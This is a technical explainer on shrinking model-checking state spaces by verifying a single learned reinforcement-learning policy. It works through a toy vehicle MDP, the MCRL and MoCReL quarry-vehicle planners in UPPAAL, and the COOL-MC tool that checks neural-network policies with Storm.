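# Verifying a learned policy instead of the whole system: reinforcement learning that shrinks what a model checker must explore

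## What a model checker explores, and what a fixed policy removes

Model checking is a method for proving that a system has a stated property. The field began in 1981 with papers by Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson in the United States and, independently, by Joseph Sifakis in France. An engineer writes a formal model of the system and states the property in a precise language. A program called a model checker then explores the states the model can reach and decides whether the property holds. If the property fails, the checker also finds an execution that shows the fault (Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis, *Turing Lecture*).

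Model checking scales poorly because the number of states grows exponentially as designers add components or variables. One remedy is to train a controller with reinforcement learning first, then explore only the behaviour that controller allows. The remaining model can be far smaller than the original, but the conclusion applies only to that controller. Other methods use learning to guide a search whose bounds still hold for every controller, or add a shield, a component that blocks the agent's unsafe actions.

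### States, actions and policies

Much of this work models the system as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a finite set of states, an initial state, a finite set of actions and a transition function T, where T(s, a, s') is the probability that the system moves from state s to state s' when the agent takes action a. Labels mark the states that matter for the property being checked. The MDP specifies probabilities for the outcomes of each action, but not for which action the agent chooses.

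A small example is a vehicle with four states: start, midway, goal and crash. At start it can choose "short", which leads to goal with probability 0.95 and to crash with probability 0.05, or "long", which always leads to midway. At midway it can choose "careful", which leads to goal with probability 0.99 and to crash with probability 0.01, or "fast", which leads to goal with probability 0.90 and to crash with probability 0.10. Goal and crash are final.

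A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2021) uses the term strategy and defines it more broadly, as a function from the whole history of a run to a probability distribution over actions, so a strategy can use memory and randomisation. Neither is needed for the most common question, the probability of reaching some set of states, because a policy that always takes the same action in a given state can attain the highest probability, and another such policy the lowest. The vehicle has four policies of this kind.

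| At start | At midway | Probability of a crash | States reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| long | careful | 0.01 | all four |
| short | careful | 0.05 | start, goal, crash |
| short | fast | 0.05 | start, goal, crash |
| long | fast | 0.10 | all four |

### What the checker computes

The specification is the property to check, written in a temporal logic, a notation for claims about how a run unfolds. For example, "the vehicle crashes with probability at most 0.02" becomes P≤0.02 [F crash], where F means "eventually". This limits the probability that a safety property, "the vehicle never crashes", fails. "All tasks always finish eventually" is a liveness property. Kot (2003), in *The State Explosion Problem*, distinguishes the two by their counterexamples. A finite part of a run can refute a safety property, since nothing that happens after a crash can undo it. Refuting a liveness property takes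 a complete run, such as one that loops forever without finishing the last task.

A model checker must first find the reachable states, which are those that can be reached from the initial state by some sequence of transitions. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on the open-source model checker Storm, describes the usual procedure. The program starts from the initial state, generates each state's successors under every available action, skips any state it has already found, and continues until no new state appears. The tutorial's running example is Orchard, a children's board game in which the players throw a die to pick all the fruit before a raven arrives. A small version with two kinds of fruit has 90 states, and the full game has 22,469.

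Next comes the arithmetic. Write x(s) for the highest probability, over all policies, of ever reaching crash from state s. Then x(crash) = 1 and x(goal) = 0, and for the remaining states

x(s) = max over actions a of [ Σ over s' of T(s, a, s') · x(s') ].

At midway the two candidates are 0.01 and 0.10, so x(midway) = 0.10. At start they are 0.05 for "short" and 0.10 for "long", so x(start) = 0.10. Replacing max with min gives x(start) = 0.01, so the crash probability lies between 0.01 and 0.10 under any policy. On larger models, where such equations can depend on each other in loops, checkers mostly use value iteration, which computes better and better approximations to the solution.

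An MDP satisfies a specification only if the specification holds under every policy. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker define satisfaction this way, and *The P operator*, a manual page for PRISM, another widely used model checker, describes it the same way. The vehicle meets the specification "crash with probability at most 0.10" but fails "at most 0.02", because at least one policy crashes with probability above 0.02.

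Storm's documentation includes an example in which four processes follow a protocol to elect a leader, modeled as an MDP with 3,172 states. Storm verifies that a leader eventually emerges with probability 1. It then returns an error when asked for the probability that this happens within 40 steps, because the answer depends on how the open choices fall and the user has not specified whether to take the minimum or the maximum. The minimum is 0.3828125, or 49/128.

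### State explosion

For simple reachability properties, the work of solving the equations grows only polynomially with the size of the MDP, according to Kwiatkowska and colleagues. The obstacle is the size of the MDP itself, which grows exponentially with the size of its description. According to Kot, the base of this exponential depends on the number of local states in each process, the number of values each variable can take, and how far the components determine one another's states. Tightly coupled components produce fewer combinations of states.

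In the lecture slides *State explosion*, Tripakis (2019) compares a circuit that has 2^10 = 1,024 states, which a modern model checker handles easily, with the first-level cache of a single Intel processor core. The cache holds 64 kilobytes, so it has about 2^512,000 possible states. He thinks decades of better algorithms have helped greatly but have not solved the state explosion problem.

Probabilistic models are even harder to check. According to Storm's developers, most techniques need the full system in memory and must then solve very large systems of equations. Memory can also run out before exploration begins. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) studies an MDP of intensive-care treatment that is small enough to check whole when each state is just a number. Writing out all 47 clinical features as separate variables would produce model files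 of several gigabytes, which are too large for model checkers to load.

Another limit, Sifakis said in an interview with Communications of the ACM, is that it can be very hard to build a faithful model of a complex system, especially where software runs on hardware. Fixing a policy may reduce the state explosion, but it does not make the model more faithful.

### A policy learned from reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns a policy by trial and error. It observes the current state, takes an action, and receives the next state and a numerical reward. Over many runs, it adjusts its policy to increase the expected total E[Σ γ^t · r_t], where r_t is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The policy can be a Q-table, which stores a learned score for each state-action pair, or a neural network that maps states to actions.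 Training needs only a simulator that produces one successor state at a time, so it is possible even when a model has too many states to list.

This procedure does not guarantee safety. In *COOL-MC*, Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2022) present a tool that connects reinforcement learning to Storm, and they point out that rewards are generally not expressive enough to encode complex safety requirements. Even in the vehicle example, the policy with the highest expected reward may not be the safest. Suppose the vehicle earns 1 for arriving at goal and nothing otherwise, with γ = 0.9. Going "short" is worth 0.95, while going "long" and then driving "careful" is worth 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891, because the reward arrives one step later. The best policy by this measure therefore goes "short", and it crashes five times as often as the safest one.

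The choice at midway then barely affects the reward. An agent that has settled on "short" rarely reaches midway, so a bad early guess there can go uncorrected throughout training. We assume this has happened and the learned policy chooses "short" at start and "fast" at midway.

### The induced Markov chain

Once the policy is fixed, the action in each state is no longer open, and only chance remains. The result is a Markov chain, which amounts to an MDP with a single choice per state. Its transition probabilities are

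P(s, s') = T(s, policy(s), s').

This is the induced Markov chain of the MDP under the policy. *COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026), a later study that applies the tool to bridge maintenance, writes the same formula with an observation function between the state and the policy. The agent in that study sees the true state, so the function changes nothing, but it lets the formula also cover agents that see something else.

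The construction runs as follows.

1. Put the initial state on a list of states to process.
2. Take a state off the list and query the policy for its action in that state.
3. Add to the chain every successor that this action reaches with positive probability, and record the probability. Ignore all other actions.
4. Put each successor that has not appeared before on the list, and go back to step 2 until the list is empty.

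The model checker then works on the finished chain. Gross gives a depth-first version that also stops at states that no longer matter for the property. For example, checking whether the vehicle ever crashes doesn't require exploring beyond a crash. The size of the chain can therefore differ between properties, even under the same policy.

In the vehicle example, the policy returns "short" at start, so the procedure adds goal and crash to the chain, with transition probabilities 0.95 and 0.05. Both states are final, so the list empties. The chain contains three of the four states. Because the policy fixes the action, the equation for start no longer takes a maximum over actions: x(start) = 0.95 · 0 + 0.05 · 1 = 0.05.

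Applying the policy while building the model saves memory. Building the entire MDP first and then removing the unused actions produces the same chain, but the full model must still fit in memory. Volk and colleagues take this second approach in their tutorial, where Storm computes an optimal policy for Orchard from the full model and then applies the policy to it. This is useful for asking further questions about a policy. To save memory, the policy must be obtained without the full model, and reinforcement learning can provide such a policy.

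The formula also requires a policy that depends only on the current state. Gross lists this among the tool's requirements, along with discrete states and actions. If a policy has finite memory, that memory can be made part of the state, but this makes the model larger. If a policy is permissive, meaning that it allows several actions in a state, the restricted model is still an MDP because some choice remains.

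Whether a policy may remove a choice depends on a more basic condition, which is who makes that choice. According to Kwiatkowska and Parker, the open choices in an MDP can represent, for example, the instructions a controller issues or the order in which parallel components run. An engineer who deploys a controller decides its instructions, but nobody decides the order, so a check that fixed one convenient order would prove something about a system that does not exist. In the leader-election protocol, for instance, the open choices determine which message moves next, and the purpose of the check is to cover the worst case over them. Where a model mixes the agent's choices with those of an environment, a sound restriction removes the agent's and keeps the rest. Timed games, which are models with clocks, make that division explicit.

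### How much of the model falls away

Fixing the policy can greatly reduce the number of states to explore, as an idealised example shows. Suppose every state offers 4 actions, each action has 2 possible outcomes, and no two paths meet, so the model is a tree. Full exploration covers 4 × 2 = 8 successors per state, which gives 8^10 = 1,073,741,824 leaves after 10 steps. Under a fixed policy, each state has only the 2 outcomes of one action, which gives 2^10 = 1,024 leaves after the same number of steps.

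The full tree has 4^10 times as many leaves as the restricted tree, a little over a million, entirely because of the agent's choices. The remaining factor of 2^10 comes from random outcomes, which no policy can remove. With 20 random outcomes per action instead of 2, the restricted tree would still have 20^10 leaves, roughly ten trillion. The method therefore suits systems in which the agent has many options but each action has few random outcomes. Even then, the tree grows exponentially with the number of random events.

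Fixing a policy removes a smaller share of the states in real models than the tree suggests, because different paths can lead to the same state. In Orchard, picking an apple and then a cherry leaves the same fruit on the trees as picking them in the opposite order, so the checker stores the resulting state once. Rejecting an action therefore removes a state only if accepted actions can't reach it by another path.

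Orchard is a poor candidate for the method because the players have a decision to make only when the die shows the basket and more than one kind of fruit is left. Volk and colleagues report 29,354 choices (pairs of a state and an available action) across the 22,469 states of the full game. A policy keeps one action per state, so it directly removes 6,885 of these choices, under a quarter. It also removes the choices in any states that become unreachable. The vehicle's policy removes one state in four. One has to measure how much a given policy removes from a given model.

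### What the value for one policy settles

The figure of 0.05 is exact for the learned policy because the model checker accounts for every possible run. Simulation would only estimate it. With 1,000 runs, the standard error would be about 0.007, and a rare kind of crash might not occur in any of them. Kwiatkowska and Parker count this exhaustiveness among the key strengths of probabilistic model checking over methods based on random sampling. For larger models, the checker approximates the solution numerically, with a default precision of 10^-6 in Storm. When Volk and colleagues loosened the precision to 0.1, the computed probability of winning Orchard fell from 0.6314 to 0.5815 for the same game. Storm also offers an exact mode, but even its results are exact only relative to the probabilities written into the model.

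Now suppose the specification limits the crash probability to 0.02. The learned policy fails, at 0.05, but going "long" and driving "careful" would meet the limit, with a crash probability of 0.01. The failed check shows only that the learned policy exceeds the limit. Showing that no policy meets it would require computing the minimum crash probability over all policies, or at least a lower bound on that minimum above 0.02.

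If the limit were 0.06, the learned policy would pass, which would prove that the MDP has at least one policy within the limit. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker call the search for such a policy "strategy synthesis" and distinguish it from verification, which requires every policy to comply.

A policy that is optimal for one objective can fall far short of the best policy for another. In the game Orchard, Volk, Heck and their co-authors took the policy that maximises the chance of winning and found that it collects all the cherries before the raven arrives with probability 0.773, compared with 0.912 for a policy chosen for that purpose. If a specification required at least 0.8, this policy would fail even though the game has another that would pass.

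The learned policy's bad choice at midway doesn't affect the result, because no path under the policy leads there and so the policy is never queried there. Policies that differ only in whether they drive "careful" or "fast" at midway induce the same chain and receive the same crash probability of 0.05. This is correct for the modelled system, since the difference never shows in any run. But the choice matters if the real vehicle can reach midway in a way that the model omits, for example because a closed road forces a detour. From midway, the learned policy crashes with probability 0.10, twice the figure that the check returned. Running the construction again with midway as the initial state would reveal this, but it would require exploring every state the policy can reach from there.

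## MCRL and MoCReL: a learned table that plans the work of vehicles in a quarry

The vehicle in the earlier example worked alone, and its model had no clocks. Researchers at Mälardalen University in Sweden also verify only a trained policy, but for groups of vehicles whose tasks take uncertain amounts of time. They introduced their method, MCRL (Model Checking + Reinforcement Learning), in 2020 and rebuilt it in 2022. MoCReL (Model-checked Compressed Reinforcement Learning), also from 2022, extends MCRL to more kinds of task. Each version stores the policy as a Q-table.

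### The quarry

The problem comes from Volvo Construction Equipment, which wants to run a quarry with autonomous machines. Wheel loaders dig stones out of a pile and load them into trucks. The trucks carry the stones to a primary crusher, then take the crushed stones to a secondary crusher. A vehicle whose battery runs low has to go to a charging point.

*Verifiable and Scalable Mission-Plan Synthesis for Autonomous Agents*, the 2020 paper by Gu, Enoiu and colleagues that introduced MCRL, lists four kinds of requirement. Vehicles must carry out each task at the right place (a "milestone"), do the tasks in the right order, finish within a time limit, and respond to events such as a low battery.

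A path-finding algorithm plans the routes between milestones in advance, avoiding fixed obstacles. The policy then decides where each vehicle goes next and which task it starts. A separate layer of the control system handles moving obstacles, including other vehicles on crossing paths. Gu and colleagues assume that this layer works, so their check does not rule out collisions between vehicles.

The planning problem resembles job-shop scheduling, in which jobs compete for machines. That problem is NP-hard even when all durations are known. In the quarry, each task's duration varies between a best case and a worst case, and journey times vary because a truck may find its destination occupied and have to wait. A fixed timetable works badly here because it would set the start of unloading before anyone knows when loading will end. The vehicles need a policy that specifies an action for whatever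 situation arises.

### The quarry as a timed game

The group uses UPPAAL, a model checker for timed automata. A timed automaton is a state machine with clocks, variables that all advance at the same rate and can be reset to zero by a transition. Conditions on the clocks determine how long the automaton may stay in a location (one of its discrete states) and when it may leave.

Suppose loading a truck takes between 5 and 8 minutes. The automaton resets a clock x to zero when it enters the location "loading". It may stay there only while x ≤ 8 and may leave only when x ≥ 5. It can therefore leave at any time from 5 to 8 minutes after entering, and the model assigns no probabilities to these times.

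A timed game divides the transitions of such a model between two sides. The vehicles control when they set off and when they start a task, and the environment controls when the journey or task ends. A policy assigns to each state one or more controllable actions, or the option to wait. It wins if every run it allows reaches the goal, whatever the environment does. Fixing a policy removes only the vehicles' options, so every possible duration stays in the model.

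Each vehicle in the quarry has its own automata for movement and for tasks, and the checker has to explore them all in combination, so each added vehicle makes the search much larger. The group had found this with an earlier planner. In *TAMAA*, Gu, Enoiu and Seceleanu used UPPAAL itself to make plans, by having it search the model for a run in which the vehicles finish all their tasks within the time limit. If such a run exists, UPPAAL returns one, or the fastest one on request, and that run serves as the plan. They measured this search with 3 milestones and 3 tasks on a machine with 16 GB of memory.

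| Vehicles | States explored | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,661 | 0.01 s |
| 3 | 159,632 | 2 s |
| 4 | 2,058,132 | 20,160 s (5.6 hours) |
| 5 | out of memory | out of memory |

Adding work for a single vehicle lengthened the search much less than adding vehicles did. With one vehicle, 100 milestones and 100 tasks, the search took 14 seconds and explored 712,721 states. The search with four vehicles explored about three times as many states but took 1,440 times as long. Gu and colleagues attribute the slowdown from extra vehicles to the additional clocks and to the many orders in which the vehicles' actions can interleave.

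A TAMAA plan also depends on favourable timing. Travel times are constants in its model, and the search picks each task's duration from the allowed interval as if the vehicle could choose it. If loading takes longer than planned, the plan may contain no instruction for the resulting situation.

### How MCRL trains and checks a policy

Gu and colleagues cite work from 2009 in which other researchers used reinforcement learning to guide a model checker's search. MCRL instead uses reinforcement learning to produce a whole policy before the check begins.

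First, UPPAAL simulates the model at random for a chosen number of rounds, each lasting at most T time units, and draws every uncertain duration uniformly from its interval. It keeps a round's state-action pairs only if the vehicles finish all their tasks or one of them reaches a deadlock, a state from which it can do nothing more.

Each recorded pair then receives a score. If the vehicles finished the mission at time C, the reward is

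(T − C)².

With T = 100, finishing at time 40 earns 3,600, while finishing at time 80 earns 400. The square makes finishing early much more valuable than finishing just within the limit. Pairs from a round that ended in deadlock receive a fixed penalty.

A separate program feeds the scored pairs to Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Q-learning adjusts the score of each pair until the scores satisfy

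q(s, a) = E[ R(s, a) + γ · max over a' of q(s', a') ],

where R(s, a) is the immediate reward, s' is the next state and γ is the discount factor. The score of an action thus includes the best that the vehicle can expect afterwards.

The states in the table are much coarser than the states of the model. An entry records how many rounds of work the vehicle has finished, its current task and milestone, which events have occurred, and how far every vehicle has got with its tasks. Vehicles that follow the table therefore have to keep each other informed while they work. Each entry also contains a time, but the vehicle ignores the time when it looks up an action, because time can take infinitely many values.

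The researchers then insert the finished table into the UPPAAL model and add one automaton per vehicle, called the conductor. Whenever its vehicle is idle, the conductor finds the table entries that match the current situation, picks the action with the highest score and sends the corresponding command to the vehicle's movement or task automaton. If several vehicles need to go to a milestone with room for only one, the vehicle with the highest-scored action goes first and the others wait. The movement and task automata now act only on a conductor's command, so the model no longer includes actions with lower scores.

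UPPAAL explores all the remaining behavior, which includes every order in which the conductors can act and every duration. Gu and colleagues formulate properties to check, including that a vehicle performing a given task is always at the right milestone and that it has always finished the preceding task.

The time-limit query requires the clock to be within the limit in every reachable state where a vehicle has finished all its tasks. A vehicle that never finishes also satisfies this condition, so proving that a vehicle finishes on time requires a second query showing that it finishes at all.

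### The comparison of 2020

Gu and colleagues compared MCRL with TAMAA and UPPAAL Stratego, an extension of UPPAAL that can compute winning policies for timed games by exhaustive search. They ran the tests on a laptop with 16 GB of memory. The map had 6 milestones and 4 fixed obstacles, and the number of vehicles ranged from 2 to 6.

Stratego ran out of memory with more than 2 vehicles, and TAMAA with more than 4. MCRL produced a result in every case. TAMAA was faster than MCRL with 3 vehicles, but with 4 TAMAA took over 5 hours and MCRL took about 3 minutes. MCRL's computation time grew almost linearly from 2 vehicles to 6, but five measurements are too few to show that this would continue. The paper labels the times as query-checking times, so they may leave out simulation and training.

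The three programs were answering different questions, which makes the comparison uneven.

| Method | Who picks the task durations | What the search covers | What a negative answer means |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMAA | the planner | every plan | no plan meets the requirement |
| UPPAAL Stratego | the environment | every policy | no policy can guarantee the goal |
| MCRL | the environment | one learned policy | this policy fails, another may succeed |

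Stratego has the hardest task, since it must find a policy that wins against all possible durations or establish that none exists. MCRL deals with the same uncertainty about durations but checks only one candidate policy. Much of its search also happens in simulation, and its count of explored states excludes the states visited there. TAMAA's problem is easier than the other two in one respect, because it can assume convenient durations, but it searches all plans and can return the fastest.

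Gu's doctoral dissertation, *Formal Methods for Scalable Synthesis and Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2022), describes the search-based methods as sound and complete, and the learning-based method, MCRL, as sound but not complete. A sound method returns only policies that meet the requirement, and a complete method finds such a policy whenever one exists. MCRL lacks the second guarantee, a trade-off that lets it handle more vehicles.

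### Letting the checker consult the table

For the 2022 versions, the group moved the whole procedure into UPPAAL Stratego. Stratego normally works in the opposite order. It first solves the full game by exhaustive search to compute a safe policy, then learns within that policy. The group extended the tool so that it could also check a policy that came from learning alone.

In the 2020 version, simulation finished before learning began, so the last round was as random as the first. Stratego instead passes each suitable run to the learner immediately. The unfinished table makes higher-scored actions more likely in the next run, so the simulated vehicles reach the goal more often as training goes on.

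The conductors are gone. When the checker reaches a state with several controllable actions, it looks up their scores in the table and follows only the best. Gu, Jensen and colleagues (2022), in *Correctness-guaranteed strategy synthesis and compression for multi-agent autonomous systems*, the paper on MoCReL, define the resulting policy σ exactly. Let q be the discrete part of a state, meaning everything except the clocks, and let A(q) be the set of options available to the vehicles there. Then

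- if the table has no entry for q, σ(q) = A(q);
- if it has entries, σ(q) contains every option in A(q) that has the highest score.

Suppose a truck can drive to crusher C with score 50, drive to crusher D with score 50 or wait with score 20. The checker explores both journeys and ignores waiting. If training had never reached this situation, the checker would explore all three options. The policy is therefore permissive, and the restricted model is still a game. It contains the environment's choices, the choices between tied actions and everything the vehicles might do in situations the table does not cover.

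This treatment of gaps keeps the check sound, because the checker does not skip any behaviour merely for lack of training data. However, a table with many gaps removes little from the model. Each gap gives the checker more to explore and more chances to find a run that violates the requirement.

The main requirement in MoCReL is a liveness property, written A<> φ, where φ stands for "the vehicles have finished all their tasks". The property is satisfied if every run reaches a state in which φ holds. The checker therefore follows paths through states in which φ is still false. If a path returns to an earlier state, deadlocks, or reaches a state where the system can wait forever, then some run never reaches φ, so the policy fails and the checker returns the path as a counterexample.

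The model includes clocks, but the learned table leaves them out. A clock can take infinitely many values, so UPPAAL groups them into zones, which are sets of clock values described by inequalities such as 5 ≤ x ≤ 8, and treats a location together with a zone as one symbolic state. A table without clocks is compatible with this because the policy prefers the same action throughout a zone. If the table could prescribe one action for x < 6 and another from 6 onwards, the checker would have to split the zone at 6. A table with one entry per clock value would need infinitely many entries. Gu and colleagues suggest storing zones in the table as a possible solution, but leave it for later work.

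Without clocks, the policy can't distinguish a truck that is ahead of schedule from one that is late unless a discrete variable records the difference. The models contain one such workaround, a monitor that represents a falling battery level by raising an alert when a timer passes a threshold. The checker can still verify time limits because the clocks keep running in the model, but training has to find a policy that meets those limits without using the clocks. Whether it succeeds depends largely on how the designer sets up the reward.

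### Why the check covers every run of the random policy

Training and checking use different versions of the same model. Stratego needs probabilities to simulate the game, so it turns the timed game G into a stochastic timed game P. In P, the environment draws each duration from a distribution, uniform by default, and the learned policy, here called σ°, breaks ties at random with equal chances. The checker works with G itself and with σ, which is σ° without the probabilities. This difference raises the question of whether a check of G under σ applies to the policy trained in P.

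A theorem by Gu and colleagues addresses this. Write Out(P | σ°) for the set of runs that can occur when σ° controls P, and Out(G | σ) for the runs of G under σ. Then

Out(P | σ°) ⊆ Out(G | σ).

Every run of the random policy is also a run of the model that the checker explores. The proof is by induction on the steps of a run. Both sets of runs start from the same initial state, so it remains to check the next step of a run of P under σ° that has stayed within G under σ so far.

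1. The environment may act. In P it draws its action at random from those that the model permits. G permits the same actions and σ has no control over them, so the step is possible in G too.
2. A vehicle may act. Under σ° it picks an action with the highest score, or any available action if the table has no entry. σ allows exactly the same actions.
3. Time may pass. Any delay that P and σ° permit is also open in G under σ.

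Whichever case applies, the longer run lies within Out(G | σ), and by induction so does the whole run.

If all runs in the larger set have a property, then so do all runs in the smaller one. So if the check shows that the vehicles always finish in G under σ, they also always finish under the random policy. The same holds for any other way of breaking ties, such as always taking the first action on the list, because σ allows every tied action.

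The inclusion doesn't hold in the other direction, because removing the probabilities can add behaviour. If training uses loading times of 5 to 7 minutes because longer ones are rare, but the game allows up to 8, the game contains runs that the simulator can never produce.

Ties can also make a policy that works in practice fail the liveness check. A truck might have two equally scored actions, "unload" and "drive round the block", where the second returns it to the same situation. The random policy chooses "unload" half the time, so the probability that the truck keeps driving for 20 turns is about one in a million, and it eventually unloads with probability 1. But the checked model includes the run in which the truck drives round the block forever without completing its work, so the check fails.

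A check can therefore fail because of a run that the random policy would take with probability zero. If a requirement must hold on every run, passing the check in G means that it also holds in P. This does not follow for a claim that some run exists, such as "the vehicles can finish within an hour", because the run that satisfies it in G might be missing from P.

The theorem applies to the finished policy, which takes only top-scored actions. During training, the simulator also tries lower-scored actions to explore, and the check does not cover those runs. The guarantee also would not cover a vehicle that kept exploring at work.

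### What happens after a failed check

MoCReL trains a policy and checks it. If the check fails, it trains again with more simulated runs, and it repeats this until a policy passes. Gu and colleagues prove that any policy the loop returns satisfies the liveness property. This is true almost by construction, since the loop returns only policies that have passed the check. But the loop may never return a policy. If no policy can win the game, the loop cannot detect this and keeps training.

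More training helps when the counterexample passes through situations that are missing from the table. If the counterexample includes an action that the table recommends, the researchers advise the designer to inspect the model or the reward rather than add more training runs.

They illustrate the second case with a robot that has to catch a cat, which will run off after N minutes. The learner minimises

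time − caught × REWARD,

where "caught" is 1 if the robot has caught the cat and 0 otherwise. This formula takes no account of the limit of N minutes, so the learned policy may be too slow. It pays the reward in the right cases only if the designer multiplies it by the condition time ≤ N. A designer who accidentally tells the learner to maximise the original formula will get a policy that spends as much time as possible and never catches the cat. Q-learning will fill a table either way, and the mistake shows up only in the check.

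The next round of training does not use the counterexample itself. When they published, the researchers were working on using it to direct the learning, and they expected this to make training much more efficient.

### Deleting what the check did not use

Q-learning produces a large table. It includes scores that the learner needed to rule out bad actions, and scores for situations that the final policy never enters. In MoCReL, whenever the model checker looks up a state and follows a best-scored action, it marks that entry. Once the policy passes the check, MoCReL deletes every unmarked entry.

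In one model with 2 wheel loaders and 4 trucks, this reduced a table of almost 78,000 rows to fewer than 50. In another model, the table's file shrank from 103 MB to 0.05 MB. Short tables suit vehicles with little memory, and engineers can read them in full.

The deletion preserves the property that the checker has just verified, because the table keeps every action the proof depended on. The vehicles either never reach the deleted states on their way to the goal or have only one option in them. Other properties may need a new check. The search for a liveness counterexample stops at the goal, so it leaves any entries for later behaviour unmarked, and a requirement about what vehicles do after finishing could depend on those entries.

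Compression also removes what the policy learned about states that are unreachable in the model. In the earlier four-state example, it would delete the entry for midway. If the real vehicle ended up there, the full table would at least give it an action, though possibly a bad one, while the compressed table would allow either action.

### Results of the 2022 versions

The rebuilt MCRL planned for 6 vehicles in 7.9 or 14.8 minutes on a laptop, depending on which of two implementations of Q-learning it used. The exhaustive search for timed games handled 5 vehicles but failed at 6, so the learned policy extended the range by only one vehicle. In 2020 that kind of search, run through Stratego, had failed at 3. The two limits are not directly comparable, because the group had since adapted the models and used a different laptop.

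On longer missions, with only 2 vehicles but more than 5 milestones and tasks, MCRL performed much worse than exhaustive search, whose running time rose only slowly with the number of tasks. At 10 milestones and 10 tasks, fewer than 10% of MCRL's attempts produced a policy that covered all eventualities.

Exhaustive search becomes harder when many vehicles act side by side, since it must follow every interleaving of their actions. Learning becomes harder as tasks are added, because it starts with random actions and earns no reward until a run happens to reach the goal. As a crude illustration, suppose that a run succeeds only if the vehicles pick the right action ten times in a row, with a one-in-three chance each time. Then one random run in 59,049 succeeds on average. The rebuilt MCRL also learned only from runs that reached the goal, so it had almost nothing to learn from on hard missions.

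MoCReL also trains on unsuccessful runs, so that bad actions receive low scores. It handles tasks that vehicles must do together, such as a loader filling a truck, and tasks that an event triggers, such as charging. Gu and colleagues tested it on 50 randomly generated versions of the quarry, using a machine with 256 GB of memory. MoCReL found a policy that passed the check in 41 of them. The table below shows eight versions, including four of the nine failures.

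| Vehicles | Crushers | Chargers | Task durations | Training runs | Training time | Q-table before and after compression | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 0 | uncertain | 5,000 | 13 min | 5.6 MB, 0.03 MB | passed |
| 4 | 6 | 0 | fixed | 5,000 | 28 min | 103 MB, 0.05 MB | passed |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | uncertain | 100,000 | 4.8 h | 1.4 MB, 0.6 MB | passed |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | uncertain | 2,000 | 4.5 min | 9.4 MB, 0.03 MB | passed |
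| 3 | 2 | 2 | uncertain | 100,000 | 3.5 h | 49 MB, none | failed |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | uncertain | 100,000 | 2.4 h | 0.7 MB, none | failed |
| 5 | 3 | 0 | uncertain | 100,000 | 13 min | 112 MB, none | failed |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | uncertain | 100,000 | 15 min | 121 MB, none | failed |

The number of vehicles doesn't reliably predict how hard a quarry is to solve. The method solved a quarry with 6 vehicles in 13 minutes but failed on one with 2. The researchers conclude from comparing the second and third rows that uncertain durations made training much harder. The quarry with 4 vehicles, 6 crushers and fixed durations needed a twentieth as many training runs as the one with 3 vehicles, 3 crushers and uncertain durations.

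Even that does not explain every result. The two quarries with 3 vehicles and 2 chargers have the same value for every parameter that the paper lists, including the trucks' capacity, yet one passed after 2,000 runs and the other failed after 100,000. Anyone who wants to know whether the method works on a new quarry has to try it. Volvo expects to run between 2 and 8 vehicles at a site, and these experiments used at most 6.

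The compression figures also vary. The 0.05% figure is the best case, and in the third row the compressed table is still over 40% of the original. These figures compare two versions of the stored table. They don't measure how much of the model the policy removed, and the paper doesn't report how many states the checker explored under each policy. MoCReL reduced one table to fewer than 50 rows, which suggests that the vehicles face few real decisions once the policy is fixed, but the checker still has to go through every combination of durations between those decisions.

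The last quarry in the table, with 4 vehicles and 5 crushers, shows most clearly what the exhaustive check adds to simulation. The researchers trained policies for it on just 100 to 500 runs and estimated by simulation how often the vehicles reached their goal. The estimate was above 97% every time, with no variation between experiments, so the simulated vehicles must have rarely failed. Yet even 100,000 training runs did not produce a policy that passed the check. One possible explanation is a gap or a tie in the learned table, as described above, which a random policy almost always gets past but which still fails the check. Another is a rare sequence of durations that leaves the vehicles stuck. An engineer could work out which it is from the counterexample, but not from the simulation estimate.

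## COOL-MC: checking a neural network's decisions one reachable state at a time

MoCReL keeps its policy in a table, and its checker allows every option in situations the table does not cover. A neural network computes a score for each action from the numbers that describe a state, so it returns an action in every state, including states that never came up in training. This suits models with too many states for a table. However, an engineer cannot read the policy row by row, or tell from the network whether its action in an unfamiliar state is any good.

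Gross and colleagues released COOL-MC in 2022. It builds the Markov chain that a neural network policy induces and passes the chain to the model checker Storm. COOL-MC checks a single policy in any environment that the PRISM language can describe, whereas MCRL plans missions for groups of vehicles.

### How Storm gets the network's actions

The user supplies an MDP written in PRISM and a property to check. A PRISM model consists of variables and commands. Each command names an action, states when it is available and lists its possible outcomes with their probabilities. If s is 0 at start, 1 at midway, 2 at goal and 3 after a crash, four commands describe the choices in the earlier vehicle example:

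```
[short]   s=0 -> 0.95:(s'=2) + 0.05:(s'=3);
[long]    s=0 -> 1.0:(s'=1);
[careful] s=1 -> 0.99:(s'=2) + 0.01:(s'=3);
[fast]    s=1 -> 0.90:(s'=2) + 0.10:(s'=3);
```

Here s' is the value of s after the step. With more variables, a file of similar length can describe millions of states.

OpenAI Gym is a standard interface between learning algorithms and simulators. If a Gym environment matches the PRISM model, the user can train the agent there. Otherwise COOL-MC presents the PRISM model itself through the same interface, generating successors directly from the commands without building the whole MDP. Gross and colleagues trained all their networks with deep Q-learning, which replaces the Q-table with a network that outputs the scores. The networks had three or four layers and 128 or 512 neurons.

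Storm normally expands every available action in each state. COOL-MC changes this step with callbacks, which are functions that one program passes to another to run at a fixed point. When Storm reaches a new state, the callback feeds the state's features, such as a taxi's coordinates and fuel level, to the network and gets an action back. Storm then adds only the states that action can lead to, which yields the induced Markov chain.

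The tool's documentation, *MC PIA*, also describes a mode that checks the policy during training, by default every 100 training runs, and saves a new version only if the checked probability has improved. Because these checks take time, the developers recommend training for reward first and turning on the checks once the reward is acceptable.

### Why the architecture does not matter

Many methods for verifying neural networks analyse the network's internal calculations, so they must support each type of layer and take longer on larger networks. Gross and colleagues cite a method by Bacci and Parker, which encodes the policy in mixed-integer linear programs and therefore works only for certain architectures. COOL-MC needs only the network's output for one input at a time, so the construction works the same way for any kind of network and only the time per query changes.

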